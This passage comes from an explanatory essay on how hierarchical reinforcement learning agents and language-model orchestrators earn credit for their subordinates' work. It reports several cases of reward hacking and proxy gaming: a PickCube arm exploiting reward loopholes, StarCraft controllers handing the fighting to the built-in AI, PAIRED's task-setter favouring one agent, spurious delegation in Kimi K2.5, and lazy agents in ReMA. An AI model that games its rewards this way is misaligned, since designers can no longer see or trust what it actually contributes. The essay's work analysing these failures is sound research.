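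The forecaster passes if the reference is the unguided worker, because both earn 1.9, but it may fail if the reference is an earlier version of the manager that usually named C. So the two definitions can give different results for the central case here. The unguided worker is the right comparison for asking whether a manager helps, but a manager can match the worker's reward while giving up an available gain.

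The choice of reference also affects the remedy. Liu and colleagues train a policy for the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their objective includes a penalty that grows as the policy's visits to states and actions diverge from those of the reference policy. If the reference is the unguided worker, naming C would incur a penalty, but naming A would not, because it doesn't change what the worker does. This guard against reward hacking could therefore favour a manager that makes no difference.

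### If the score is high, is anything wrong?

If the only goal is to clear the rubble, it hardly matters who deserves the credit when the manager is indifferent or hands-off, as long as the worker and the map stay the same. No other targets would have scored higher, and the only waste is the compute used to run the manager. Credit does matter with the forecaster and the stuck manager, because the team could have scored 2.1 and nobody would learn that from a log full of 1.9s.

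It also fails when the designer wanted guidance that would still work after a change. Suppose a cheaper worker replaces the old one. It clears A as reliably as before, but clears B only 20% of the time and C 10% of the time unless the manager sends it there. If naming B raises the chance of clearing B to 80% without reducing reward elsewhere, the team gets 1.8 from naming B and 1.2 from naming A. A manager that always names A now loses a third of the available reward. Its earlier average of 1.9 didn't reveal this weakness, because the old worker had been clearing B without help.

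A funder may also have to decide whether to keep paying for the manager. On the original grid, a funder who judges managers by targets cleared would keep one that always names A and drop one that names C, although only the one that names C adds to what the unguided worker earns. The hands-off manager has chosen correctly every time but still adds nothing, so it is worth keeping only if there will be other episodes in which it would name something useful.

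### Goals that come apart on a new map

A new map can expose a problem even when the training reward had no flaw. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that only matched the intended one during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often skipping the coin. The reward had always been for getting the coin, but going right had earned the same reward during training.

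In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

The hands-off manager could fail in the same way. On its training maps, "name the nearest block" and "name the block that most helps the team" lead to equally good results. On a new map with a wide gap in the wall, where the worker could easily clear C on request, the manager may go on naming the nearest block. This differs from the problems of the forecaster, whose training reward already favoured the wrong target, and the stuck manager, which was already falling short in training. An indifferent manager on a new map may not be pursuing any goal. Langosco and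 colleagues require the behaviour to look more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of an unoptimised device, and always naming A out of habit might not qualify.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the distinction to agents that set their own targets. It treats an agent's skill at carrying out its targets as a matter of capability and the validity of those targets as a matter of goals. Its agents use an estimator to reject bad targets, including unreachable ones. A check on reachability alone would not catch the manager on the new map, because the nearest block is reachable.

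Training on other maps may not prevent this if too few of them separate the proxy goal from the true one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does clearly worse on the true one. They proved that, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, training for the highest average return can accept a policy that pursues the proxy goal whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall from the best average that training tolerates. If 1% of the maps reward naming C and training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it can accept a manager that always names the nearest block. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a similar result, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals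 may lead to misgeneralisation. A few distinguishing levels can still help a great deal, as in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looking for such levels deliberately. An adversary picks the levels where the policy has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its return and the best possible return there. Policies that come close to minimising this worst-case regret provably avoid the problem, though current training methods don't always find them. For a manager, the levels could include different workers as well as different maps. But if a worker ignores every target, all managers have zero regret, so the adversary has no reason to choose that worker.

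The order of training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then another, then offered them pairs of objects, most of them new combinations. Preferences from the first stage persisted even for features that were absent from the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents also came to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. These were single-level agents in small mazes. If managers learn the same way, one that learns to name nearby blocks while its worker is weak may keep that preference after the worker can reach C.

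## Workers that succeed without the manager: evidence from reinforcement learning

No published experiment seems to show a trained manager earning its reward by naming positions that its worker would have cleared anyway. An appendix may well contain such a result that no one has noticed, because any comparison between a trained manager and a random one could have produced it. The closest evidence comes from hierarchies whose workers appear to have learned the task by themselves, and from other systems in which one part got credit for another's success.

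Luo and colleagues use the term low-level dominance for when a manager accommodates a passive worker and the agent gets stuck. They put HIRO in this group because of the way it rewrites old targets. In their plots of HIRO's paths, though, the manager had to set distant targets to draw the worker along, which is different from setting easy ones. A stuck agent also scores badly, so anyone watching the score would notice, whereas on the rubble grid the score is high and wouldn't alert them to a problem.

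### A student project on picking up a cube

In a 2026 report for a reinforcement learning course, three Stanford students came closer to testing whether a manager mattered. They had planned to study whether a manager trained with one robot arm could be reused with another, but soon found that they first had to ask whether the manager helped at all. The report covers a single task, and its key comparison is between two training runs.

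In the PickCube task, a simulated arm has to grasp a cube and carry it to a target position. The experiment compared several HIRO-style hierarchies with a flat baseline (a single policy with no manager) and recorded the best results of each within 500,000 steps.

| Design | Best success rate | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flat baseline | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| HIRO-style targets (positions of gripper and cube) | 0.00 | 0.14 |
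| The same, with extra rewards | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Targets relating gripper, cube and goal | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| The same, compressed from six numbers to four | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Compressed targets, with extra rewards | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The flat baseline needed about 200,000 steps. The best hierarchy reached the same success rate after roughly 500,000, and its reward levelled off lower.

The students spent much of their effort on the rewards, and nearly every version had a loophole. At first they penalised the worker for the distance between the manager's target and the actual positions of the gripper and the cube, so the worker lost reward because the cube hadn't moved, even when the gripper was nowhere near it. They then switched off the cube part of the penalty until the gripper held the cube, and the worker learned never to grasp it. Next they tried a potential-based bonus, which the worker gained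 by grasping the cube and lost by dropping it. This closed the loophole, but the arm still rarely learned to grasp.

Other fixes failed in similar ways. With a reward for moving closer to the cube, the gripper hovered just above it. With a bonus for lifting, it raised the cube slightly and stopped. With a bonus for holding still near the goal, it learned to stop just inside the threshold instead of placing the cube accurately. The students also tried rewarding the manager only for moving the cube, which stopped the hovering but gave the agent too little to learn from.

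These loopholes are proxy gaming, but we can't tell from them whether the manager's targets helped. To test that, the students trained two hierarchies that differed only in how much task reward the worker received. In one run, they kept the weight of the task reward in the worker's total reward at 0.5 throughout, and the success rate reached 1.0. In the other, they gradually lowered the weight from 0.5 to zero, so that the worker had to rely on the manager's targets, and the agent never learned the task.

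The students concluded that the worker had been learning from the task reward and that the manager contributed little. This is plausible, because the flat baseline learned PickCube without a manager. If they are right, the manager was reinforced whenever the arm delivered the cube, even though its choice of target had little effect on the outcome.

The comparison, however, shows only that the targets were not enough by themselves. They could still have helped a worker that also had the task reward. The targets described positions but not whether the gripper was open or closed, so even an excellent manager might have been unable to convey how to grasp. Success also stayed near zero from the start of the second run, when the worker was still getting some task reward. The weight may have fallen before the worker had learned to grasp, leaving the manager without a competent worker to direct at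 any point. A more direct test would keep the weight at 0.5 and replace the manager's targets with random ones. If the arm still succeeded every time, the manager's targets would have made no difference to success.

Another result fits the students' reading. They froze a trained manager and trained a new worker under it for an arm with a weaker grip. This did worst of the methods they compared, though the new worker had to learn from scratch.

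### StarCraft units that left the fighting to the game

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu, et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found solutions their designers hadn't expected. One concerns the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which a separate learned controller directs each unit in a small battle. In early experiments the reward kept rising, and the researchers took this to mean the controllers were learning to fight as a team.

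When the researchers watched the games, they saw the units run outside the area that the learned controllers governed. There, the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle fairly well. They then changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could no longer step in.

As on the rubble grid, the reward recorded a good result without showing who had produced it. But there was no manager naming targets here, and the controllers' decision to leave the area affected the result, whereas naming A on the rubble grid changes nothing. The built-in AI took over because the units left, and the team presumably did better that way than if its untrained controllers had stayed to fight. The controllers would therefore get credit in a test that compared the result with and without their decision to leave, even though they had avoided the task the researchers wanted them to learn.

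### A task-setter that helped its partner

Dharna and colleagues also describe a failure in PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020 for generating training tasks automatically. PAIRED trains a task-setter alongside two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist. The task-setter's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so if the antagonist scores 8 and the protagonist 3, the reward is 5. The task-setter gets nothing for an impossible task, because both agents fail, or for a trivial one, because both succeed. It should therefore learn to set tasks that are possible but that the protagonist hasn't mastered.

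Dennis and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot, with the task-setter changing the resistance of a joint while the robot moved. The task-setter appeared to distinguish between the two agents, making the task easier for the antagonist and applying stronger forces to the protagonist. This widened the gap in their scores, and training failed. The researchers never fully worked out how the task-setter recognised the agents. The agents may have begun to visit different states, so that the robot's state revealed which agent was in control. The antagonist may even have learned to return to states that identified it.

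Like PAIRED's task-setter, a manager with a target bonus chooses another agent's task and gains when that agent succeeds. But the task-setter changed the antagonist's result, while a manager that names A collects a bonus for something that would have happened anyway. The task-setter also gained when the protagonist failed, and a target bonus doesn't reward another agent's failure.

The case also shows that subtracting a comparison score can fail as a remedy. PAIRED subtracted one, but the task-setter could lower it by setting tasks that were hard for the protagonist. If a designer rewards a manager for how far its worker outperforms an unguided one, the manager must have no way to make the unguided worker do badly.

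### Why a worker ignores its targets

A manager's choices make no difference when its worker ignores them. The PickCube project suggests this can happen when a worker has direct access to the task reward, because it may do better by pursuing the task its own way. Suppose the worker on the three-position grid has time to clear only one block. It can clear A with probability 0.9 or C with probability 0.5, and each block is worth 1. The manager names C, and the designer adds a reward $\alpha$ for clearing the named block. Going to C is then worth $0.5(1 + \alpha)$ to the worker and going to A is worth 0.9, so the worker does better by ignoring the manager when $\alpha$ is below 0.8. Reward hiding avoids this by rewarding the worker only for clearing the named block.

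The worker's view of its environment may matter too. In a 2025 report for the same Stanford course, another student trained a paddle to survive falling rocks, with a manager that chose a safe group of lanes every 16 steps. A worker that could see every rock spent only 27% of its time in the chosen lanes and survived for 515 steps on average, compared with 420 for a flat baseline. Another worker, which saw its target and the three nearest rocks, stayed in the chosen lanes 53% of the time and survived for 1,031 steps.

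The student did not test a flat agent with the same narrow view, so this improvement may have come from the simpler input rather than the manager. Following the manager was not enough by itself. The worker that followed it most closely, 58% of the time, couldn't see where the rocks were and lasted only 143 steps.

Targets that change too quickly are another cause. Early in training, the manager keeps changing targets to find out which are useful, and the worker hasn't yet learned to reach any of them. Kreidieh and colleagues compare this to two agents having to agree on a language while one is still working out what to say and the other what the words mean. The worker has little reason to attend to a target that has led to something different each time.

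Luo and colleagues saw a version of this with a simulated humanoid in a maze. The humanoid has to learn to balance before it can go anywhere, so the manager has to move the targets gradually. Under HIRO, poor targets made the humanoid lose its balance and fall. How long each target lasts seems to matter less. In one of their mazes for a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues' own method succeeded about 90% of the time whether each target lasted 5, 10, 20 or 50 steps.

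*On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) points out that if a target lasts for the whole task, the manager makes one choice and leaves the entire solution to the worker. The hierarchy then effectively becomes a flat agent.

A worker may also ignore targets because it cannot reach them. If it is rewarded only on arrival and never arrives, every action earns zero, so it cannot learn to act differently for different targets. Luo and colleagues call this high-level dominance. A reward for getting closer helps only if the worker can affect the distance, and the PickCube worker couldn't affect the cube's distance until it touched the cube. If the worker also receives the task reward, that may be the only part of its reward that depends on its actions.

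### When the training record replaces the manager's choice

A missed target also creates a problem for the manager's training data, because the result may depend more on the worker's skill than on the target. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) handles this by replacing the target in the record with the state the worker reached. If the manager sets C as the target and the worker reaches A instead, the record lists A as the manager's choice.

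Editing the record lets the manager start learning before the worker is competent. The edited record correctly shows what happens when the worker goes to A, but not whether naming A would have sent the worker there, because every target has been changed to match the worker's movement. A manager trained on such records could come to favour A even if the worker ignored its targets completely.

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024) describes the same substitution for subtasks. When the worker completes a different subtask from the one the manager selected, the algorithm records the completed one as the manager's choice. According to the paper, random variation in the worker's actions therefore also varies the manager's recorded choices, which gives the manager some of its exploration. This helps when the worker wanders widely, but on the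 rubble grid the worker rarely wanders to C, so the manager would get little exploration of C this way.

HIRO's correction instead replaces the manager's target with the one that best explains the worker's actions. Even so, *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) notes that when the two targets differ, the manager's estimate for the original receives no direct update. If the manager named C and the worker went to A, the manager would learn about A, and would learn about C only indirectly. The paper's alternative is to estimate how well the current worker would do with the original target.

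*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) keeps some of the worker's failures in the manager's training data. For a fixed share of targets, the worker acts without random exploration, and the manager receives a penalty if the worker misses. This teaches the manager to choose feasible targets, but it also makes easy ones more attractive. If a penalty $b$ applied to every miss on the three-position grid, A would yield $1.9 - 0.1b$ and C would yield $2.1 - 0.5b$. The manager would do better to name A if $b$ exceeded 0.5, the same threshold as for the target bonus.

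### Giving the manager a share of the worker's reward

Inter-level cooperation, in which Kreidieh and colleagues give the manager a share of the worker's return, also helped on tasks other than apple-gathering. It raised the best return from 3,852 to 4,546 in a traffic simulation where automated vehicles try to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The flat and ordinary hierarchical agents barely improved on traffic with no automated control. The method needed half as many steps as HIRO in a task where a two-legged robot dribbles a football. In a maze, it did no better than the ordinary hierarchy when the goal lay straight ahead, but it learned several hundred thousand steps sooner for harder goals. Kreidieh and colleagues also found that the worker's behaviour changed less from one update to the next, which made the worker more predictable for the manager.

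The formula can make easy targets attractive, but whether it did so in practice is less clear. If large weights had this effect, the worker's reward should have climbed while the task reward fell. Kreidieh and colleagues found that large weights did hold back the task reward, but the worker's reward rose little beyond its level at the best weight. Their explanation is that the signal from the worker became too strong and outweighed the rest. Measuring how far away the targets were at each weight would help distinguish between the two explanations.

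Luo and colleagues offer better evidence that easy targets can become a problem. The manager did not account for what the worker could do when their distance penalty had too little weight, but too much weight made it favor reachability over exploration, and the agent began to resemble one with low-level dominance. The effect of too much weight is close to that of the target bonus in the three-position example, though Luo and colleagues did not test whether the worker would have reached those targets unprompted.

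Dividing the worker's final distance from the target by its starting distance discourages the manager from choosing nearby targets, since stopping a given distance short brings a larger penalty when the target was close. But a manager that correctly predicts where the worker will finish gets no penalty at any distance, even if the target had no effect on the worker.

### How much the choice of target explains

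By 2019, hierarchical agents such as HIRO had solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the manager's planning deserved much of the credit, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walked through mazes or pushed blocks.

In the first experiment, a flat agent learned from a mixture of experience, 70% its own and 30% from a hierarchy learning alongside it. Like the hierarchy's manager, the flat agent used rewards added up over several steps. It matched the hierarchy on three tasks and fell slightly short on the fourth. Since the flat agent had no targets to follow, most of the benefit seemed to come from the experience the hierarchy gathered.

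They then removed the manager. In a method they named Explore & Exploit, one flat agent learned to maximise the task reward and another learned to reach randomly generated goals. The two took turns controlling the robot and learned from the same pool of experience. This method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. So did a group of five flat agents that were all trained on the task reward and took control in random order. Both methods usually worked better when each agent kept control for several steps at a time.

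So the hierarchy helped mainly by making the robot explore more widely, and random goals could provide much of the same benefit. A manager may therefore look very useful compared with a worker trained without goals, but much less useful compared with one trained with random goals.

The 2019 result is consistent with HIRO's manager still being useful after training. HIRO rewards its worker only for approaching targets, so a trained worker given random targets would presumably wander. Explore & Exploit avoids this because one of its agents learns the task directly. Nachum and colleagues also warn that they studied a limited set of tasks and designs and did not test whether a hierarchy transfers better to new tasks.

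Later work suggests that hierarchy helps with more than exploration. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that hierarchical policies substantially improved offline reinforcement learning in difficult environments. In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded experience, so a manager cannot help by sending the worker somewhere new. The paper's explanation is that the best action becomes a more complicated function of the state as the goal gets further away. Learning one policy to choose an intermediate target and another to reach it can be much easier than learning a single policy that does both.

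## Orchestrators and subagents built from language models

In a team of language models, the manager is the orchestrator, and the targets it sets are written instructions. It reads a task, splits it into subtasks and writes a brief for each. Each subagent starts with little more than its brief, often works in parallel with several others, and returns a short report. The orchestrator then sends out more briefs or writes the final answer.

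The worker on the rubble grid would clear the nearest block whichever block the manager named, but a subagent does nothing until it receives a brief, so any orchestrator looks useful compared with sending no brief. A fairer comparison is a subagent that receives the user's question word for word. An orchestrator that pastes the question into a brief and copies out the reply adds only its own running cost, yet it scores well if the subagent is good at the job.

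### How one score trains an orchestrator

Most recent systems train their orchestrators with some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The algorithm runs the whole team several times on the same question. Each run, called a rollout, ends in one answer, which a checker usually scores as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each score with the others in the group. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use a typical formula, which apart from a tiny constant is

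$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_j$ is the score of rollout $j$ and $A_j$ is its advantage. If one rollout in four succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The algorithm makes every token (a word or part of a word) that the orchestrator wrote in the successful rollout more likely, and every token it wrote in the failures less likely. Depending on the design, it does the same for the subagents' tokens.

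A pointless brief in a successful rollout is therefore reinforced as much as the brief that led to the answer. Because the pointless brief doesn't affect the outcome, these updates should cancel out over many rollouts, but rollouts take a lot of compute. When every rollout in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the orchestrator gets no signal to drop its pointless briefs.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, try to get more information from each rollout. Their subagents can pause and ask the orchestrator for a clearer subtask, different tools or more time. A model then judges whether the orchestrator's original decision caused the problem, and training uses that judgement alongside the final score. For small orchestrators, this improved task success by an average of 10.0% relative to other training methods. But a subagent with a trivially easy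 brief has nothing to ask for, so the extra feedback is mostly about briefs that cause trouble.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers, benchmarks and systems. An orchestration trace records when the orchestrator created subagents, what tasks it gave them, what they returned and when it stopped. Zhang tags 23 of the entries as assigning a learning signal to individual agents and eight as assigning one to the orchestrator's decisions. Only one entry explicitly estimates how the result would have changed without a particular message. Zhang picked the entries by hand, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

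The survey also notes that final outcomes may not be enough to measure the effect of creating a subagent. For example, if an orchestrator adds a fact-checker in every rollout, there are no rollouts without one for comparison.

### Which agents learn

The main designs differ in which agents they train. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). M-GRPO, introduced in *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin et al., 2025), trains the orchestrator and its subagents as separate models. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) and *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) use one model for every role and train all of it on the team's result. LEAD-RL (Wu et al.) also uses one model but filters the credit that subagents receive.

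| System | Who learns | Orchestrator's signal | Subagents' signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Orchestrator | Task result plus two temporary bonuses | None |
| M-GRPO | Everyone, as separate models | 90% correct answer, 10% format | 50% a judge's rating, 40% correct final answer, 10% format |
| WideSeek-R1 | Everyone, as one model | Team advantage | The same advantage |
| LEAD-RL | Everyone, as one model | Team advantage | The same advantage, filtered by a judge |
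| Avalon-M1 | Everyone, as one model | Team advantage | The same advantage |

The Kimi Team froze the subagents because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did well. A frozen subagent is part of the orchestrator's environment. It can't learn to work around the orchestrator, as a worker with access to the task reward sometimes can. But it can't improve either, so the orchestrator may learn to avoid subtasks that a trained subagent could have handled.

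### Extra rewards for splitting up the work

The Kimi Team call their method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. The orchestrator's reward is

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the quality of the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, to prevent what the team call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and never tests whether splitting the work would be better.

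A reward for creating subagents encourages the orchestrator to create useless ones. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and describe it as reward hacking. Their remedy is the middle term, which rewards the orchestrator when subagents finish their subtasks. This term closely resembles the target bonus on the rubble grid, because it rewards the manager for a worker's success whether or not the subtask was worth doing.

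A made-up example shows what each term can and can't prevent. Let $r_{\text{parallel}}$ be the number of subagents divided by ten and $r_{\text{finish}}$ be the share of subtasks finished, with both weights set to 0.5. Suppose an orchestrator working alone gets the answer right 60% of the time. Delegating four useful subtasks raises that to 70%, and delegating pointless ones leaves it at 60%.

| Orchestrator's choice | Subtasks finished | Reward with the parallel bonus only | Reward with both bonuses | Reward with neither |
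|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four useful subtasks | 80% | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Ten hopelessly vague subtasks | 10% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Ten trivial subtasks | 100% | 1.10 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

With only the parallel bonus, ten vague subtasks earn more reward than four useful ones. Adding the finishing bonus reverses that, but then ten trivial subtasks, such as "repeat the date given in the question", earn the most.

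The Kimi Team therefore anneals both weights, lowering them gradually to zero during training. In the example, if the two weights stay equal, useful subtasks become the best choice once the weights fall below 0.125. At zero, the orchestrator gains nothing from trivial subtasks.

Annealing the bonuses to zero corrects the reward, but the orchestrator still has to unlearn the habit of writing trivial subtasks. If it writes useful subtasks in only 1% of rollouts when the bonuses disappear, a group of eight rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one rollout with useful subtasks. Annealing also doesn't penalise trivial subtasks, which end up earning the same reward as working alone.

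The team also limit the number of critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run in parallel. At each stage, they count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and its subagents take 30, 12 and 5, the stage counts as 31. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, creating more subtasks helps only if it reduces the number of critical steps. But it doesn't necessarily hurt, since adding ten one-step subagents to the same stage would leave the count at 31.

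The Kimi Team describes the finishing term in the reward as a guide to "valid and effective decompositions" and does not discuss trivial subtasks. Accuracy and parallelism rose together during training, but the rise in parallelism is weak evidence of good delegation because one of the bonuses rewards it directly. The results on broad searches, which require collecting many separate facts, are more persuasive. Compared with a single agent, the team of agents raised the F1 score (which combines accuracy and completeness) from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut the time needed by a factor of up to 4.5. Adding pointless subtasks can't produce that speed-up, because they don't shorten the longest path.

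It is less clear how much of this gain came from the orchestrator's judgement. A broad search often has an obvious split that a fixed rule could make, such as one subagent per company on a list. The Kimi Team also filled the training set with tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. That makes delegation worth learning, but an orchestrator trained this way may keep delegating on tasks that don't need it.

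Other work shows that the amount of parallel activity is a poor measure of its value. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares the average number of subagents running at once with the time that parallel work saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant subagents can inflate their speed-up figure, which divides the total number of steps by the number on the critical path. If an orchestrator takes 10 steps and one subagent takes 20, the figure is 1. If three more subagents repeat the same 20 steps in parallel, the figure rises to 3, though the team finishes no sooner. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) nevertheless rewards the orchestrator for parallelism, based on how many calls it makes in each round.

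### Does the orchestrator's training help?

Hong and colleagues compared three ways of training a research system: updating both the orchestrator and its subagents, updating only the orchestrator, and training a single agent with all the subagents' tools. Updating both earned the highest training reward, and the single agent earned the lowest. Updating both also beat updating only the orchestrator on three research benchmarks. But the two-level system trained on twice as many processors as the single agent, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the value of having a manager.

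In WideSeek-R1, a lead agent and its subagents have to fill in a table of facts from many sources. The lead agent's only tool calls subagents, up to ten at a time. Xu and colleagues tested the same small model, with four billion parameters, in four arrangements.

| | Single agent | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Before their training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After their training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

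The figures are F1 scores for individual table entries. Before any of this training, using subagents already raised the score by 11 points. The untrained lead agent may have been splitting the work well, or the task may have been so easy to divide that almost any split would work.

Xu and colleagues also swapped the trained and untrained models between roles. With untrained subagents, putting the trained model in the lead role raised the score by about as much as training only the subagents did. This is good evidence that the trained lead agent did something useful, because the subagents were the same with either lead agent. But the lead agent also assembles the final table, so it may have become better at that rather than at writing subtasks. On stricter measures, such as whether a whole row is correct, training the subagents helped more.

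They also divided each rollout's training signal by the number of agents in it. Otherwise, rollouts with many subagents would dominate the update, and the lead agent might keep creating subagents without improving the answer. They acknowledge that they still can't use the shared signal to distinguish a bad plan from a badly executed subtask.

Wu and colleagues found that training the orchestrator can make a team worse. They began with a model trained to imitate recorded examples, then applied three kinds of reinforcement learning and tested each resulting model on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions.

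| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Everyone, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Everyone, filtered credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

In LEAD-RL, a judge model labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The team's failure can't reduce the credit for a helpful report, nor can its success increase the credit for a harmful one. Accuracy differs by only a few points, which may partly be noise, but the number of critical steps falls substantially.

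LEAD-RL applies its filter only to subagents. The orchestrator still gets the full team advantage, so the method can stop rewarding a misleading report in a successful rollout while still rewarding the brief that produced it. Even in the best system, about 59% of reports were neutral, a label that covers duplicated work, generic findings and anything the judge was unsure about. An orchestrator could therefore be sending many unnecessary briefs and still get full credit for right answers.

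Comparing accuracy with and without delegation gives a better idea of its value. Before the imitation training, allowing the original model to use subagents changed accuracy from 59.0% to 58.0%. After LEAD-RL, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. The trained team clearly benefited from delegation, but we can't tell whether the gain came from better briefs, better subagents or better use of the reports.

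### When the worker idles

Shared rewards can also produce the opposite problem, in which the worker is a lazy agent, a team member that contributes little but still gets reinforced by the team's reward. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in ReMA, a two-agent system for solving maths problems.

ReMA's manager, called the meta-thinking agent, plans the solution and sets intermediate goals. Its worker, called the reasoning agent, does the calculations. The two take turns writing, and both are the same model with different instructions. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every turn gets the same credit. After training, the worker often sent back a blank message or a summary of what the manager had just written, and the manager solved most of the problem. In the rubble grid, by contrast, the worker does the whole job and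 the manager is idle.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each message affected the next one. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. They blocked attention to one message throughout the network and compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. The size of the change is the message's influence. In the untrained system both agents had substantial influence, but after ReMA training the worker had much less than the manager. (A large influence doesn't prove that a message helped, since a misleading instruction also changes what comes next.)

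On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the ReMA-trained pair 74.4%. Adding a prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6% and narrowed the gap in influence between the two agents. Dr. MAMR, the paper's own method, reached 78.4%. The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three problems and could easily be chance. The 20-problem difference between ReMA and Dr. MAMR is stronger evidence that laziness was lowering the score.

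They trace the laziness to ReMA's training formula, which divides each rollout's training signal by its number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. Suppose two rollouts both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets half the signal in the short rollout and a sixth in the long one. Choices that end the conversation early are therefore reinforced three times as strongly, other things being equal. Early in training, rollouts with a lazy agent did tend to have fewer turns.

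Zhang and colleagues say that when two rollouts both fail, the formula also favours the shorter one by penalising it less. This looks like a mistake, because dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty on each turn larger, which should discourage short failures more. If it is a mistake, the formula encourages laziness mainly on problems that the team can solve with an idle worker.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't end it. Dr. MAMR therefore also gives credit for influence, which it averages over similar messages from different rollouts. A third change rewards the worker for discarding its earlier attempts and starting again when that helps. The score of 78.4 reflects all three changes together.

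The formula doesn't determine which agent idles. A manager that handed over the whole problem in its first message could also finish in few turns. ReMA's manager writes first and can do the maths itself, which may be why the worker became redundant. WideSeek-R1's lead agent can't take over the subagents' work because it has no search tools. But WideSeek-R1's training formula has a similar side effect, because dividing by the number of agents reinforces the lead agent's behaviour more strongly after a success with few subagents than with many.

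### Avalon-M1 and credit for the whole organisation

Avalon-M1 is the best evidence that a team can learn to work together without any attempt to separate its members' contributions. A CEO agent can hire up to eight specialists, decide their roles and dismiss them. The agents share files and a message board. They all use the same 120-billion-parameter model, and every token they write in a rollout gets the same advantage, apart from a few exclusions for faults such as endless repetition. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 in 147 environments, including software projects, trading and scientific research.

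Rewards count only if the agents earn them before a deadline, so the organisation has a reason to divide the work well and avoid pointless messages. Zarov and colleagues also penalise the CEO's organisation for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allows. Like PARL's parallel bonus, this penalty makes the model practise teamwork, but it also means a full roster isn't evidence that the CEO needed every hire.

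Training raised the average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%, averaged over single agents and three sizes of organisation. The trained model with up to eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. The score rose from 23.8% to 39.0% on olympiad proof problems and from 21.4% to 37.0% on JobBench, a test of professional work. Software results were mixed, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 48.3% to 41.6%. Two other models that hadn't trained in this setting mostly did worse as organisations than alone. They may have been poor at teamwork or unfamiliar with the tools.

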